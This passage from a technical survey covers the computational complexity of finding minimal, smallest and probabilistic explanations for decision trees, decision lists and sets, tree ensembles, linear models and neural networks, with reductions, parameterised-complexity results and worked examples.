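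The difficulty of recognising a model that refuses every applicant matters even if nobody would use one, because the same question arises within models that use both classes. For example, a decision list can start with the rule "if g = 0, then class 0", where g is a new feature, continue with the terms of a DNF formula as rules for class 1, and end with a default rule for class 0. If the example with g = 1 and every other feature 0 gets class 1, then any explanation for it must contain g, and {g} alone is enough exactly when the formula is a tautology. In general, checking whether a set of features guarantees a decision means checking whether the part of the model that remains after we fix those features always gives the same class.

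### Dropping features one at a time

If we can check guarantees quickly, we can find a minimal one by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time, as long as those left still guarantee the decision. For a decision tree, each check takes linear time, since we only need to see whether a leaf of the other class is still reachable. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) describes this procedure and explains that it works because we can always drop some single feature from a non-minimal guarantee and still have a guarantee.

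Their version goes back to the beginning after each deletion, but one pass is enough. Suppose we can't drop f from the current set because some example of the other class agrees with e on all the remaining features. That example still agrees with e after we drop more features, so f stays necessary. The procedure therefore takes n checks.

Consider the tree for L that tests x, then y, then z where necessary, and the example e = (0, 0, 1) with class 0. We can drop x, because y = 0 and z = 1 lead to class 0 on both sides of the root. We can't then drop y, because (0, 1, 1) has class 1, and we can't drop z, because (0, 0, 0) has class 1. The result is {y, z}.

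The method also gives minimal global explanations for trees. The conditions on a path to a leaf of class c force that class, so Ordyniak and colleagues start with such a path and drop its conditions one at a time. For a global contrastive explanation, they start with a path to a leaf of the other class. Finding a minimal explanation of any of the four kinds therefore takes polynomial time for trees, but finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard when parameterised by k.

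The same procedure works on a decision list, but each step now requires solving a satisfiability problem. In L, we can drop x for the same example only if no example with y = 0 and z = 1 has class 1. Only r2 and r4 could assign class 1. Rule r2 requires z = 0, and r3 always applies before r4, so we can drop x.

To see whether we can also drop y, we check whether any example with z = 1 has class 1. r4 decides such an example only if r3 fails, which requires y = 1, and r1 fails, which then requires x = 0. The example (0, 1, 1) meets both conditions, so we can't drop y. We can answer such questions by hand for L, but in a list with 500 rules, one question can involve hundreds of formulas, each with up to 499 clauses.

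*On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) shows that, for any kind of model, finding a minimal abductive explanation is at least as hard as deciding whether every example gets the same class. If every example does, the empty set is the only minimal explanation. Otherwise, the empty set isn't an explanation. We can therefore answer the same-class question by finding a minimal explanation and checking whether it is empty. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal explanation for decision sets or lists.

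Even verifying that A is a minimal explanation requires checking two types of claim. The first is that A guarantees the class, which is a coNP claim because one counterexample would refute it. The second is that A has no superfluous features. This is an NP claim because we can prove it by giving, for each feature, an example that matches the rest of A but is classified differently. Problems that combine one claim of each type form the class DP. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that verifying a minimal explanation is DP-complete for decision sets.

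*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) finds the same divide for a wider range of queries about a classifier. All nine types it considers are tractable for decision trees but NP-hard for DNF formulas and decision lists, as they are for random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network.

### Smallest guarantees are harder than NP

Finding a minimal abductive explanation of a decision list takes n satisfiability questions, one for each feature. Finding a smallest one seems to take far more, because it is hard both to choose the features and to check that they guarantee the class. We want to know whether *there is* a set of at most k features such that *every* example that agrees with e on them gets the same class. Problems of this form, "is there a y such that for all z some quickly checkable condition holds", make up the class Σ2p, the second level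 of the polynomial hierarchy, which contains both NP and coNP. If a problem is Σ2p-complete, researchers expect no polynomial-time algorithm to solve it, even with a subroutine that answers every NP question instantly.

| Model | Checking a guarantee | Finding a minimal one | Finding a smallest one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
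| Decision set or list | coNP-complete | n NP questions | Σ2p-complete |
| Random forest or neural network | coNP-complete | n NP questions | Σ2p-complete |

Barceló and colleagues proved the result for neural networks using Shortest Implicant Core, a problem that Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ2p-complete. Given a DNF formula and a set X of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, the problem is to decide whether at most k of these conditions are enough. According to *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009), it remains Σ2p-hard even if the answer may be almost n times as long as the shortest one.

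Since DNF formulas and decision sets are so similar, it may seem that Umans's result applies directly to decision sets. But X may leave some features open, whereas an example gives every feature a value. Consider a decision set with default class 0 and these terms:

- y1 = 1 and a = 0
- y2 = 1, a = 1 and b = 0
- y3 = 1 and b = 1

If y1, y2 and y3 are all 1, some term applies whatever a and b are, but no two of these three conditions are enough. So if X consists of these three conditions, the shortest answer has size three. An explanation of an example can be shorter because it may also use the feature a. For the example in which y1, y2 and y3 are 1 and a and b are 0, the set {y1, a} guarantees the class with only two features.

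Barceló and colleagues prevent this by making k + 1 copies of the formula, each with its own version of every feature outside X. The new model assigns class 1 only if all the copies are true. An explanation with k features misses at least one copy, so fixing features outside X doesn't help. The new model is no longer a DNF formula, so the proof doesn't cover decision sets. It still works for neural networks because they can represent any Boolean circuit.

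#### A construction for decision sets

A different construction does cover them. It starts with the standard Σ2p-complete problem: given a DNF formula φ over variables x1, …, xn and y1, …, ym, is there a choice of the x values that makes φ true for all y values? The decision set has a feature for each y variable, features pi and qi for each xi, and extra features u0, …, un. Fixing pi = 1 represents the choice "xi is true", and fixing qi = 1 represents "xi is false". The default class is 0, and the terms are:

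- u0 = 0, u1 = 0, …, un = 0 (a single term)
- ui = 1 and pi = 1, for each i from 1 to n
- ui = 1 and qi = 1, for each i from 1 to n
- u0 = 1 together with t, for each term t of φ, where pi = 1 replaces "xi is true" and qi = 1 replaces "xi is false"

In the example to explain, every pi and qi is 1 and every other feature is 0. The long term gives this example class 1. The question is whether n features can guarantee this class.

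Suppose that a set A of n features does. For each i from 1 to n, A must contain pi, qi or ui. Otherwise we could set ui to 1, pi and qi to 0, and all the other u features to 0, and no term would apply. So A contains exactly one feature from each of these n groups, which leaves u0 and all the y features free. Now set u0 to 1, the other u features to 0, and every p and q feature outside A to 0. Only the terms from φ can still apply, and one of them must do so for all y values. The choices recorded in A therefore make φ true for all y. (If A contains ui, then φ is true without any condition on xi, and either value will do.)

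Conversely, suppose some choice of the x values makes φ true for all y. Let A contain pi if xi is true and qi if xi is false. If all the u features are 0, the long term applies. If some ui with i ≥ 1 is 1, a term with pi or qi applies. If only u0 is 1, some term from φ applies. Therefore, A guarantees class 1.

Finding a smallest abductive explanation is thus Σ2p-complete for decision sets. The long term guarantees the class with n + 1 features, so the whole difficulty is deciding whether n features are enough.

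The hard instances need a long term. If every term has at most a conditions and one of them applies to the example, the smallest explanation has at most a features. For a fixed a, we can test all smaller sets with a polynomial number of NP questions. (Examples in the default class only require a hitting set.)

In a decision list, short rules are enough for Σ2p-hardness because the order of the rules can replace the u features. The list begins with the rule "if pi = 0 and qi = 0, then class 0" for each i. The translated terms of φ follow as rules for class 1, and the default rule assigns class 0. The example again has every pi and qi at 1 and everything else at 0. If the example gets class 0, φ is false when all the y variables are 0, whatever the x values, so the answer is no. An explanation must contain pi or qi for each i, so an explanation with n features again encodes a choice of the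 x values. If the terms of φ have at most three conditions, so do all the rules.

#### Other models, and small k

The construction for decision sets also repairs a proof about random forests. In *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) state that finding a smallest explanation for a forest is Σ2p-complete. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the smallest contradictory part of a contradictory collection of clauses. It gives each clause a feature that switches it on, and assumes that explanations contain only these switches. But an explanation can also fix the variables inside the clauses. The decision set with y1, y2 and y3 above comes from the clauses "a", "not a, or b" and "not b", which are contradictory only when all three are present. An explanation made only of switches therefore needs all three, yet {y1, a} is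 an explanation with two features. The theorem is still true, because Audemard and colleagues show how to turn any DNF formula into an equivalent forest in linear time, so the hardness result for decision sets also applies to forests.

Σ2p-completeness also occurs in a simple model without rules, the k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the k stored examples closest to a new one and takes a majority vote of their labels. Here k is the number of neighbours, not the size of the explanation. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) proves that, for binary features and distance measured by the number of differing features, finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-complete for k = 1 and Σ2p-complete for every fixed odd k ≥ 3.

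By the standard of Barceló and colleagues, decision lists are no more interpretable than neural networks when we ask for a smallest guarantee. This comparison allows explanations of any size. For a fixed explanation size k, we can try every set of k features and solve one NP problem for each. With 100 features and k = 3, that is 161,700 problems, which may be feasible if a SAT solver solves each one quickly. Short guarantees are hard in theory because each individual check can be intractable, even when k = 0.

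### Every guarantee meets every flip

Although the two kinds of explanation differ so much in difficulty, each determines the other. The minimal abductive explanations of an example are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva credit this duality to earlier work that builds on Raymond Reiter's.

The proof needs only two facts from the first section. A set is a contrastive explanation exactly when the features outside it are not an abductive explanation, and both kinds of explanation stay valid when we add features. Let F be the set of all features, and let A be any subset of F.

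- If A is abductive, then F \ A is not contrastive. No subset of F \ A is contrastive either, since adding features to it would make F \ A contrastive. Every contrastive explanation therefore contains a feature from A.
- If A is not abductive, then F \ A is contrastive, and A does not meet it.

So A is abductive exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, and the minimal abductive explanations are therefore the minimal sets that hit every contrastive explanation. The same proof with "abductive" and "contrastive" exchanged shows that the minimal contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that hit every abductive explanation.

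For the list L and e = (0, 0, 1), the minimal contrastive explanations are {y} and {z}. A set must contain both features to hit both explanations, so {y, z} is the only minimal abductive explanation, as we found by deletion. The example (1, 1, 1) has the minimal contrastive explanations {x} and {y, z}, whose minimal hitting sets are {x, y} and {x, z}. In the table for L, all examples with x = 1 and y = 1 get class 0, as do all those with x = 1 and z = 1, so both sets guarantee class 0. The set {y, z} does not guarantee it, because (0, 1, 1) gets class 1.

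The duality also covers models that give every example the same class. Such a model has no contrastive explanations, so the empty set vacuously hits every contrastive explanation and is therefore abductive. In the other direction, a contrastive explanation would have to hit this empty set, which is impossible, so none exists.

There may be exponentially many more explanations of one kind than of the other, so knowing all the explanations of one kind does not make the other kind easy to list. Take again the decision set with default class 0 and the terms "x1 = 1 and y1 = 1" through "xm = 1 and ym = 1". The all-ones example gets class 1, and its minimal abductive explanations are the m pairs {xi, yi}. A minimal contrastive explanation has to break every term by changing one feature from each pair, so there are 2^m of them. The all-zero example has m minimal contrastive explanations and 2^m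 minimal abductive ones.

When the rules are short, the branching search for decision lists can find every minimal contrastive explanation with at most, say, five features. An abductive explanation must include at least one feature from each of these, so if the smallest set that does so has four features, every abductive explanation has at least four. But those four features may not guarantee the decision, because they may include none of the features in a contrastive explanation of size 40, which is too large for the search to find.

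## Models with few rules, and votes among several models

Guarantees are hard to find even when every rule is short, but the hard instances have many rules. In a list of m rules with at most three conditions each, at most 3m features can affect the output. Ten rules involve at most 30 features, so a computer can try all 2^30 combinations of their values.

Ordyniak and colleagues prove that, for decision lists and decision sets, finding a smallest explanation of any of the four kinds is FPT when parameterised by the number of rules. The result does not limit the length of the rules or the size of the explanation, so it covers a model with ten long rules that mention hundreds of features. For decision trees, the corresponding parameter is the number of leaves of the rarer class. For example, a loan-decision tree with 500 leaves has a parameter value of six if only six leaves lead to refusal.

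For approvals, we can see directly why this helps. To guarantee an approval, an explanation has to exclude the tree's six refusing leaves, which is Hitting Set with six sets. Features that lie in exactly the same sets are interchangeable, so there are at most 63 kinds of useful feature, however many features the tree tests. Explaining a refusal is less simple, because it has to exclude 494 approving leaves. Ordyniak and colleagues cover all the cases with one method, which starts by turning the model into a circuit.

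### From a list to a circuit

A Boolean circuit computes its output through a network of gates. An AND-gate has value 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR-gate if at least one input is 1, and a NOT-gate if its only input is 0. The following steps turn a decision list into a circuit that outputs 1 exactly for the examples of class 1:

1. Create an input gate for each feature and attach a NOT-gate to it.
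2. Create an AND-gate for each rule, with one connection per condition. The condition "f = 1" comes from the input gate for f, and "f = 0" comes from its NOT-gate.
3. Divide the list into blocks of consecutive rules with the same class, and create an OR-gate for each block.
4. Add one more gate per block. For a block of class 0, this is a NOT-gate, which has value 1 if no rule in the block applies. For a block of class 1, it is an AND-gate, which has value 1 if some rule in the block applies and no earlier block of class 0 does.
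5. Connect all the AND-gates from step 4 to an OR-gate, which gives the output.

The classes alternate in the list L from the first section, so each rule is its own block. The circuit computes "(r2 and not r1) or (r4 and not r1 and not r3)", where r4 is always 1.

For a list with m rules, steps 2 to 4 create at most 3m gates. Deleting them leaves only the output gate and, for each feature, a separate pair of an input gate and its NOT-gate. Long rules add many connections to the circuit, but every connection between different features passes through the gates from steps 2 to 4.

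A decision tree needs only one AND-gate for each leaf of the rarer class, with one connection for each condition on the path to that leaf. An OR-gate combines the outputs of the AND-gates, and a NOT-gate reverses the result if the rarer class is 0. As before, deleting the AND-gates leaves a graph without cycles.

### What rank-width measures

The survey *Rank-width* (2016) defines rank-width, which appeared earlier as a parameter for anchors, through the rank of a matrix. We arrange the vertices of the graph as the leaves of a tree whose inner nodes each have three neighbours. Removing any edge of this tree splits the vertices into two groups. We record the connections between the groups in a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each vertex of one group and a column for each vertex of the other. The rank of this matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can produce all the others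 by addition modulo 2. The width of the arrangement is the highest rank over all edges of the tree, and the rank-width of the graph is the smallest width of any arrangement.

A table of rank r has at most 2^r different rows. The vertices in a group therefore fall into at most 2^r types according to their connections with the other group, and an algorithm can treat vertices of the same type alike. A graph in which every two vertices are joined by an edge has rank-width 1, because every table consists entirely of ones. An n × n grid has rank-width n − 1.

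We can bound the rank-width of the circuit for a list by first looking at the gates that remain after the deletion. If the arrangement keeps each pair together, no cut separates more than one pair, so the rank is at most 1. Putting back a deleted gate adds one row or column to each table, which raises the rank by at most 1. The whole circuit therefore has rank-width at most 3m + 1. (Connections in a circuit have a direction, but labels on the gates can record it.)

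Ordyniak and colleagues give the much larger bound 3 · 2^(3m), because they first bound a different measure, treewidth, and then convert that bound. For L, whose circuit has only 19 gates, the two bounds are 13 and 12,288. The proof works with either, since it needs a bound that depends only on m.

### Explanations as formulas

The next step is to express "S is an explanation" in monadic second-order logic. Formulas in this logic can refer to gate types and the connections between gates, and can quantify over single gates and sets of gates.

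We represent a computation of the circuit by the set A of all gates with value 1. A set A is consistent if it satisfies three conditions:

- An AND-gate is in A exactly when all its inputs are.
- An OR-gate is in A exactly when at least one of its inputs is.
- A NOT-gate is in A exactly when its input is not.

Let T be the set of input gates with value 1 in the example e. A set S of input gates is a local abductive explanation if, for every consistent set A with A ∩ S = T ∩ S, the output gate is in A exactly when e has class 1. It is a local contrastive explanation if some consistent set A agrees with T on every input gate outside S and gives the output the other value. A global explanation consists of two sets, S0 for the features fixed at 0 and S1 for those fixed at 1. The formula requires that every consistent set containing all of S1 and no gate from S0 gives the right output.

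These formulas never mention a particular feature or rule, so their length is the same for every list. We can therefore use theorems that build on Bruno Courcelle's proof that, for any fixed formula of this kind, a computer can check in linear time whether a graph of bounded treewidth satisfies it. Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics extended the result to graphs of bounded clique-width. The extension also covers bounded rank-width, because a graph of rank-width k has clique-width between k and 2^(k+1) − 1, as restated in *Almost-linear time parameterized algorithm for rankwidth via dynamic rankwidth* (2024). We also need to find the smallest solution, and *Meta-Kernelization with Structural Parameters* (2013) states that, on graphs of bounded rank-width, a computer can find in polynomial time a smallest set that satisfies a fixed formula.

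According to *Graph classes through the lens of logic* (2025), the reason is that fixed formulas can reconstruct any graph of bounded clique-width from a tree with coloured nodes. A question about the graph becomes a question about the tree, which an algorithm can answer by working upwards from the leaves. For each part of the circuit, the algorithm considers the possible choices of S within it. If two choices have the same effect on the rest of the circuit, it keeps only the smaller one. Few choices remain, because the gates in a part affect the rest only through their types.

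### Why the theorem gives no practical running time

The number of choices to remember depends on the formula as well as the rank-width. For a statement of the form "there is a set S such that for every set A", the algorithm has to record, for each S, every effect that a set A can have. If N effects are possible, there are up to 2^N collections of effects. Every further switch between "there is" and "for every" can add another exponential. Bergougnoux, Dreier and Jaffke (2022) note in *A logic-based algorithmic meta-theorem for mim-width* that the running times of such algorithms are often towers of exponentials whose height depends on the length of the formula, and that these towers are often unavoidable.

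Their own theorem avoids the towers by using a logic that allows "there is a set" but not "for every set". After some rewriting, this logic is enough for local contrastive explanations. With rank-width w and a formula of length q, the algorithm takes about 2^O(w²q) · n³ steps. For L, our bound on the rank-width gives w² = 169. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the algorithm would take more than 10^500 steps for a formula of only ten symbols and a list with eight examples.

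The theorem is therefore useful for showing that a problem is FPT, but not for solving it. The next section describes an explicit algorithm for lists with few rules that does not use circuits or logic.

### Circuits for majority votes

An ensemble consists of several models, called its members, and assigns the class that more than half of them choose. The best-known example is the random forest, whose members are decision trees. Let s be the number of members.

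We build a circuit for an ensemble of s models by having them share the same input gates and connecting their outputs to a majority gate, which outputs 1 if at least ⌊s/2⌋ + 1 of its inputs are 1. If each model is a list with at most m rules, deleting at most 3ms gates from the circuit leaves a graph without cycles. Finding a smallest explanation of any of the four kinds is therefore FPT when parameterised by s + m. For ensembles of trees, it is FPT when parameterised by s plus the largest number of leaves that any one tree has for its rarer class.

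The majority gate requires counting, so Ordyniak and colleagues use the logic of Bergougnoux and colleagues, in which formulas can require a set to have at least t elements for any number t. But that logic has no "for every set" quantifier, which the formulas for the other three kinds of explanation need, so the cited theorem proves the result only for local contrastive explanations.

The results for ensembles still hold. The majority gate has only s inputs, so an ordinary formula whose length depends only on s can require ⌊s/2⌋ + 1 different inputs of the gate to be in A. Since s is part of the parameter, the theorem of Courcelle, Makowsky and Rotics applies to this formula. Ordyniak and colleagues also state their theorem for circuits whose majority gates have any number of inputs, but the proof for those circuits needs a further argument for the three kinds with "for every set".

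### Guessing one deciding rule per list

For local contrastive explanations, the branching search for a single list extends to ensembles without using formal logic. Each list in an ensemble has its own deciding rule, so Ordyniak and colleagues try every way of choosing one target rule per list such that most of the chosen rules assign the other class.

For each combination, the search works as it does for a single list, except that it has to satisfy all the targets at once and block the rules before the target in every list. (A combination of targets that demands both values of the same feature is impossible. The published pseudocode does not check for this, so an implementation has to add the check.)

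With s lists of at most m rules each, there are at most m^s ways to choose one rule from every list, and the search tree for each choice has at most a^k leaves. The total time is O(m^s · a^k · ‖M‖²), where ‖M‖ is the size of the whole ensemble. For a fixed number of lists, the problem is therefore FPT when parameterised by k + a.

In the 2025 version, the corollary for this result uses the number of rules instead of the term size a. This must be a misprint, because the preceding lemma and the summary table both use the term size, as does the table in the 2024 version by Ordyniak and colleagues. The printed statement is true, but it already follows from the circuit method.

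With three lists of 20 rules each, there are 8,000 combinations. For a = 3 and k = 5, each search tree has at most 364 nodes, which gives at most about 2.9 million nodes in total.

We can reduce the number of combinations by choosing targets only for a bare majority of the lists. If two of the three lists assign the other class, the third doesn't matter. There are three ways to choose two lists, and if half of the rules in each list predict the other class, each choice has 10 · 10 combinations of targets, which makes 300 in total instead of 8,000. The proof for a single list still works, because every solution produces the other class in some majority of the lists. But the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of lists. For 21 such lists, even the reduced number is more than 10^16.

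### Many small members

Limiting the size of the members does not help if their number is unlimited. Ordyniak and colleagues prove this by a reduction from Multicoloured Clique. Suppose a graph has n vertices in k colours and N pairs of vertices without an edge. The ensemble has one feature per vertex, and the value 1 means that the vertex is chosen. It has three types of member:

- For each pair of vertices without an edge, n identical members vote for class 0 if both vertices are chosen and for class 1 otherwise.
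- For each vertex, one member votes for class 1 if the vertex is chosen and for class 0 otherwise.
- A further nN − n + 2k − 1 members always vote for class 0.

The ensemble has 2nN + 2k − 1 members, so class 1 needs nN + k votes. If the chosen vertices form a clique, all nN members for the pairs vote for class 1, and k chosen vertices supply the remaining k votes. A smaller clique supplies too few votes, and a larger one cannot exist because the graph has only k colours. Choosing two vertices with no edge between them loses at least n votes from the pairs, and the members for the vertices can add at most n, so the total cannot exceed nN. The ensemble therefore assigns class 1 exactly when the chosen vertices form a clique of size k.

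For example, take three vertices u, v and w with a single edge, between u and v, and let k = 2. The ensemble has 15 members, six of which always vote for class 0, and class 1 needs eight votes.

| Chosen vertices | Votes from pairs | Votes from vertices | Total for class 1 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| u | 6 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| u, v | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| u, w | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
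| u, v, w | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The all-zero example gets class 0, and its smallest contrastive explanation is the set of vertices in a clique of size k. Finding a smallest contrastive explanation is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterised by k, even when each voting model is a tree with at most two tests or a decision set with at most one term. The problem is still in XP.

Even deciding whether such an ensemble ever assigns class 1 is NP-hard, so deciding whether the empty set is an abductive explanation is coNP-hard. Finding abductive explanations and both kinds of global explanation remains hard when the sizes of the explanation and of every ensemble member are constant.

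Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) strengthen this result in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* They show that finding a smallest abductive explanation is Σ2p-complete for ensembles whose members have constant size, whether the members are trees, linear models or neural networks. They also noticed the gap in Audemard and colleagues' proof for random forests, and closed it with a reduction from Umans's Shortest Implicant Core problem.

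### Few large members

For trees, limiting the number of voting models is more useful, because we can merge a few trees into one. We attach a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each path then passes through one leaf of every original tree, and we label the end of the path with the majority class of those leaves. If there are s trees with at most m leaves each, the merged tree has at most m^s leaves.

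After removing contradictory paths, we can apply the algorithms for single trees. For a fixed number of trees, this gives a smallest local contrastive explanation, or a minimal explanation of any kind, in polynomial time. Finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard even for one tree.

Ordyniak and colleagues use another reduction from Multicoloured Clique to show that an FPT algorithm with s as the only parameter is unlikely to exist. For each pair of colours, they build a tree that votes for class 1 only if the chosen vertices of those two colours are exactly the two endpoints of an edge. The ensemble has k(k − 1)/2 such trees and k(k − 1)/2 − 1 members that always vote for class 0. Class 1 therefore needs the vote of every tree, so the chosen vertices must form a clique. The size of the ensemble depends on k and not on the size of the graph. For k = 5, it has ten such trees and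 nine constant members.

Finding a smallest contrastive explanation for an ensemble of trees is therefore W[1]-hard even when parameterised by s + k. The trees in this proof are large because each has a leaf for every edge between its two colours. The circuit method applies if the trees are small as well as few.

A similar construction for decision sets uses 2k + 1 members and at most two conditions per term. For each colour, one member votes for class 1 if any vertex of that colour is chosen. One more member votes for class 0 if two chosen vertices have no edge between them, and the remaining k members always vote for class 0. This shows why the branching search takes time m^s, since replacing this factor with a function of s alone would give an FPT algorithm for Clique.

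The complexity for ensembles of binary decision diagrams depends on whether the diagrams test the features in the same order. If they do, we can follow all of them at once, remembering only the current node in each, so s diagrams with at most w nodes per level merge into one with at most w^s nodes per level. In the 2024 version, Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding smallest explanations of all four kinds is then FPT when parameterised by s + w. If the orders differ, the problems are hard even for a constant number of diagrams of constant width. For ensembles of trees, all the hardness results hold even when the trees share an order.

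### Linear models, neural networks and weighted votes

Bassan and colleagues also study weighted votes, which boosted trees use, and ensembles of other types of model. Even very small ensembles of linear models are hard to explain. With two linear models, checking whether given feature values guarantee the prediction is coNP-complete and finding a smallest contrastive explanation is NP-complete, although both take polynomial time for a single model. With five linear models, finding a smallest abductive explanation is Σ2p-complete.

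The proof for two models starts from Subset Sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the given numbers add up to exactly t. Each number becomes the weight of a feature. One model votes for class 1 if the total weight of the features with value 1 is at least t, and the other does so if the total is at most t. If the ensemble requires both votes for class 1, it assigns class 1 only to examples whose total is exactly t. Deciding whether the ensemble ever assigns class 1 is therefore as hard as Subset Sum.

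This proof relies on very large numbers. If the weights are small integers and the number of linear models is fixed, we can find a smallest contrastive explanation in polynomial time by listing every combination of totals that occurs, along with the fewest flips that produce it. The hardness result for two linear models therefore does not apply when their weights are small.

Neural networks are different because even a single network is hard to explain. A polynomial-time algorithm can combine an ensemble of networks into one network, so explaining the ensemble is in the same complexity class as explaining a single network.

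Bassan and colleagues show that two further tasks take polynomial time when the number of trees is fixed. The first is counting the completions of a partly specified example that keep the same class. The second, assuming that the features are independent, is computing Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features according to their average effects. When the number of trees is not fixed, counting is #P-complete and computing Shapley values is #P-hard, where #P is the class of counting problems corresponding to NP.

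They conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. For example, three trees with 80 leaves each merge into a tree with at most 512,000 leaves. Thirty trees with eight leaves each also have 240 leaves in total, but the bound for their merged tree is 8^30, or about 10^27. This advice is limited because three trees may be less accurate than thirty, and the bounds are for the worst case.

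### Complexity by model and parameter

The table lists the main results for smallest explanations. In it, m is the largest number of rules in a list or set, ℓ is the largest number of leaves of the rarer class in a tree, and s is the number of members in an ensemble. "The other three" means local abductive explanations and both kinds of global explanation.

| Model | Explanation | Parameter | Complexity |
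|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Local contrastive | None | Polynomial time |
| Tree | Local abductive | k | W[2]-hard, in XP |
| Tree | Global, both kinds | k | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Tree | All four | ℓ | FPT |
| List or set | Local contrastive | k | W[2]-hard, in XP |
| List or set | Local contrastive | k + a | FPT |
| List or set | The other three | k + a | Para-coNP-hard |
| List or set | All four | m | FPT |
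| Ensemble of trees | Local contrastive | s or s + k | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Ensemble of trees | Local abductive | s | Para-NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees | All four | s + ℓ | FPT |
| Fixed number of lists or sets | Local contrastive | k + a | FPT |
| Ensemble of lists or sets | Local contrastive | s + k + a | W[1]-hard, in XP |
| Ensemble of lists or sets | All four | s + m | FPT |
| Ensemble of constant-size trees, lists or sets | Local contrastive | k | W[1]-hard, in XP |
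| Ensemble of constant-size trees, lists or sets | The other three | k | Para-coNP-hard |
| Two linear models | Local contrastive | None | NP-complete |

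## Explanations that allow exceptions or need not be the smallest

A rejected applicant might accept an explanation that holds for 99% of similar applications, or one that uses five features when four would be enough. Allowing exceptions often makes the search for an explanation harder rather than easier, and accepting a near-smallest explanation makes it easier only for some models.

### Counting the exceptions

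A set A of features is a probabilistic abductive explanation for an example e, with threshold γ, if the classifier assigns the class of e to at least a fraction γ of the examples that agree with e on A. With γ = 1, this is an exact abductive explanation. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider (2026), in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models*, also study a version that allows at most δ exceptions instead of limiting their share.

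For the list L and the example e = (0, 0, 1), which has class 0, the counts are as follows.

| Features fixed | Examples that agree | Exceptions | Fraction in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 4 | 1/2 |
| x | 4 | 3 | 1/4 |
| y | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| z | 4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| x, y | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x, z | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| y, z | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x, y, z | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The exact explanation needs both y and z, but at γ = 3/4 the set {z} is enough. Its only exception is (0, 1, 1), so {z} is also the smallest explanation with δ = 1.

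Allowing exceptions also makes global explanations smaller. The assignment x = 1 forces class 0 except for (1, 0, 0), and z = 0 excludes class 0 except for (1, 1, 0). Without exceptions, each explanation would need two conditions. Ordyniak and colleagues define no probabilistic version of local contrastive explanations, because a single example is enough to show that a change flips the class.

Allowing exceptions can make an explanation much smaller. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a linear model with 1,000 features, in which the first has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1 and the threshold is 1,250. An exact explanation for the all-ones example needs the first feature and 250 others. But if we fix only the first feature and choose the rest at random, about 500 of them will be 1, with a standard deviation of about 16. The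 class changes only if fewer than 250 of them are 1, so fixing the first feature alone preserves the class with probability above 0.999999.

A limit on the number of exceptions is much stricter when the explanation is short. Fixing two of 100 binary features leaves 2^98 examples, so even a thousand exceptions would be about 3 × 10^−27 of them.

A weakness of the fraction is that it weights every combination of feature values equally. Suppose ten binary features record an applicant's type of employment. Exactly one of them is 1 for any real person, so only 10 of their 1,024 combinations are possible. An explanation that leaves only these features open could pass the test at γ = 0.99 even if the class changed for all nine other types of employment. So a statement such as "95% of applicants like you are refused" is justified only if real applicants are spread evenly over the combinations, or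 if the calculation uses their actual distribution.

### Why dropping features one at a time fails

Fixing more features can lower the fraction of matching inputs that get the same class as the explained example, although it never breaks an exact guarantee. In the table, this fraction is 3/4 for {z} but only 1/2 for {x, z}, because also fixing x = 0 makes class 1 more common.

This means that a single pass of the deletion method, which is enough for exact explanations, can leave a superfluous feature here. With γ = 3/4, suppose we start with all three features and try to drop y, then z, then x. We can't drop y or z, since {x, z} and {x, y} reach only 1/2. We can drop x, which leaves {y, z}, but y is now superfluous.

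Making another pass over the features would fix this case, but not every case. Arenas and colleagues give a tree over three features that assigns class 0 when exactly two features are 1, and class 1 otherwise. The all-ones example gets class 1, and so do five of the eight examples overall, so the empty set is an explanation at γ = 5/8. But if any one feature is dropped from the full set, only 1/2 of the matching examples get class 1. The deletion method therefore stops at once with all three features, although none is needed.

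Arenas and colleagues prove that, for any fixed threshold above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest probabilistic explanation for a decision tree unless P = NP. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm finds even a minimal one when the threshold is part of the input, although minimal exact explanations are easy to find.

For minimal explanations, the proof by Arenas and colleagues uses a problem about formulas in which some variables are fixed and the others are chosen at random. The problem is to decide whether some of the fixed variables can be released without lowering the average number of true clauses. With the clauses "a or b", "not a or c" and "not a or d", fixing a = 1 makes 2 clauses true on average, whereas releasing a raises the average to 2.25. Arenas and colleagues show by a reduction from Clique that this problem is NP-hard even for clauses with two literals.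 A tree can then encode the average by using extra features to pick a clause at random and testing whether it is true. They left open whether finding a minimal explanation is also hard for a fixed threshold such as 0.95.

For trees, the only hard part is choosing the features. We can compute the fraction for any given set by adding up the completions that reach each leaf. The problem is therefore in XP, as in the exact case, because we can try all sets of at most k features. Arenas and colleagues note that it is also W[2]-hard.

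Allowing exceptions increases the complexity more for linear models. A smallest exact explanation can be found in polynomial time, but computing the fraction of matching inputs that receive the same class is already #P-hard, and Subercaseaux and colleagues show that finding the size of a smallest probabilistic explanation is also intractable.

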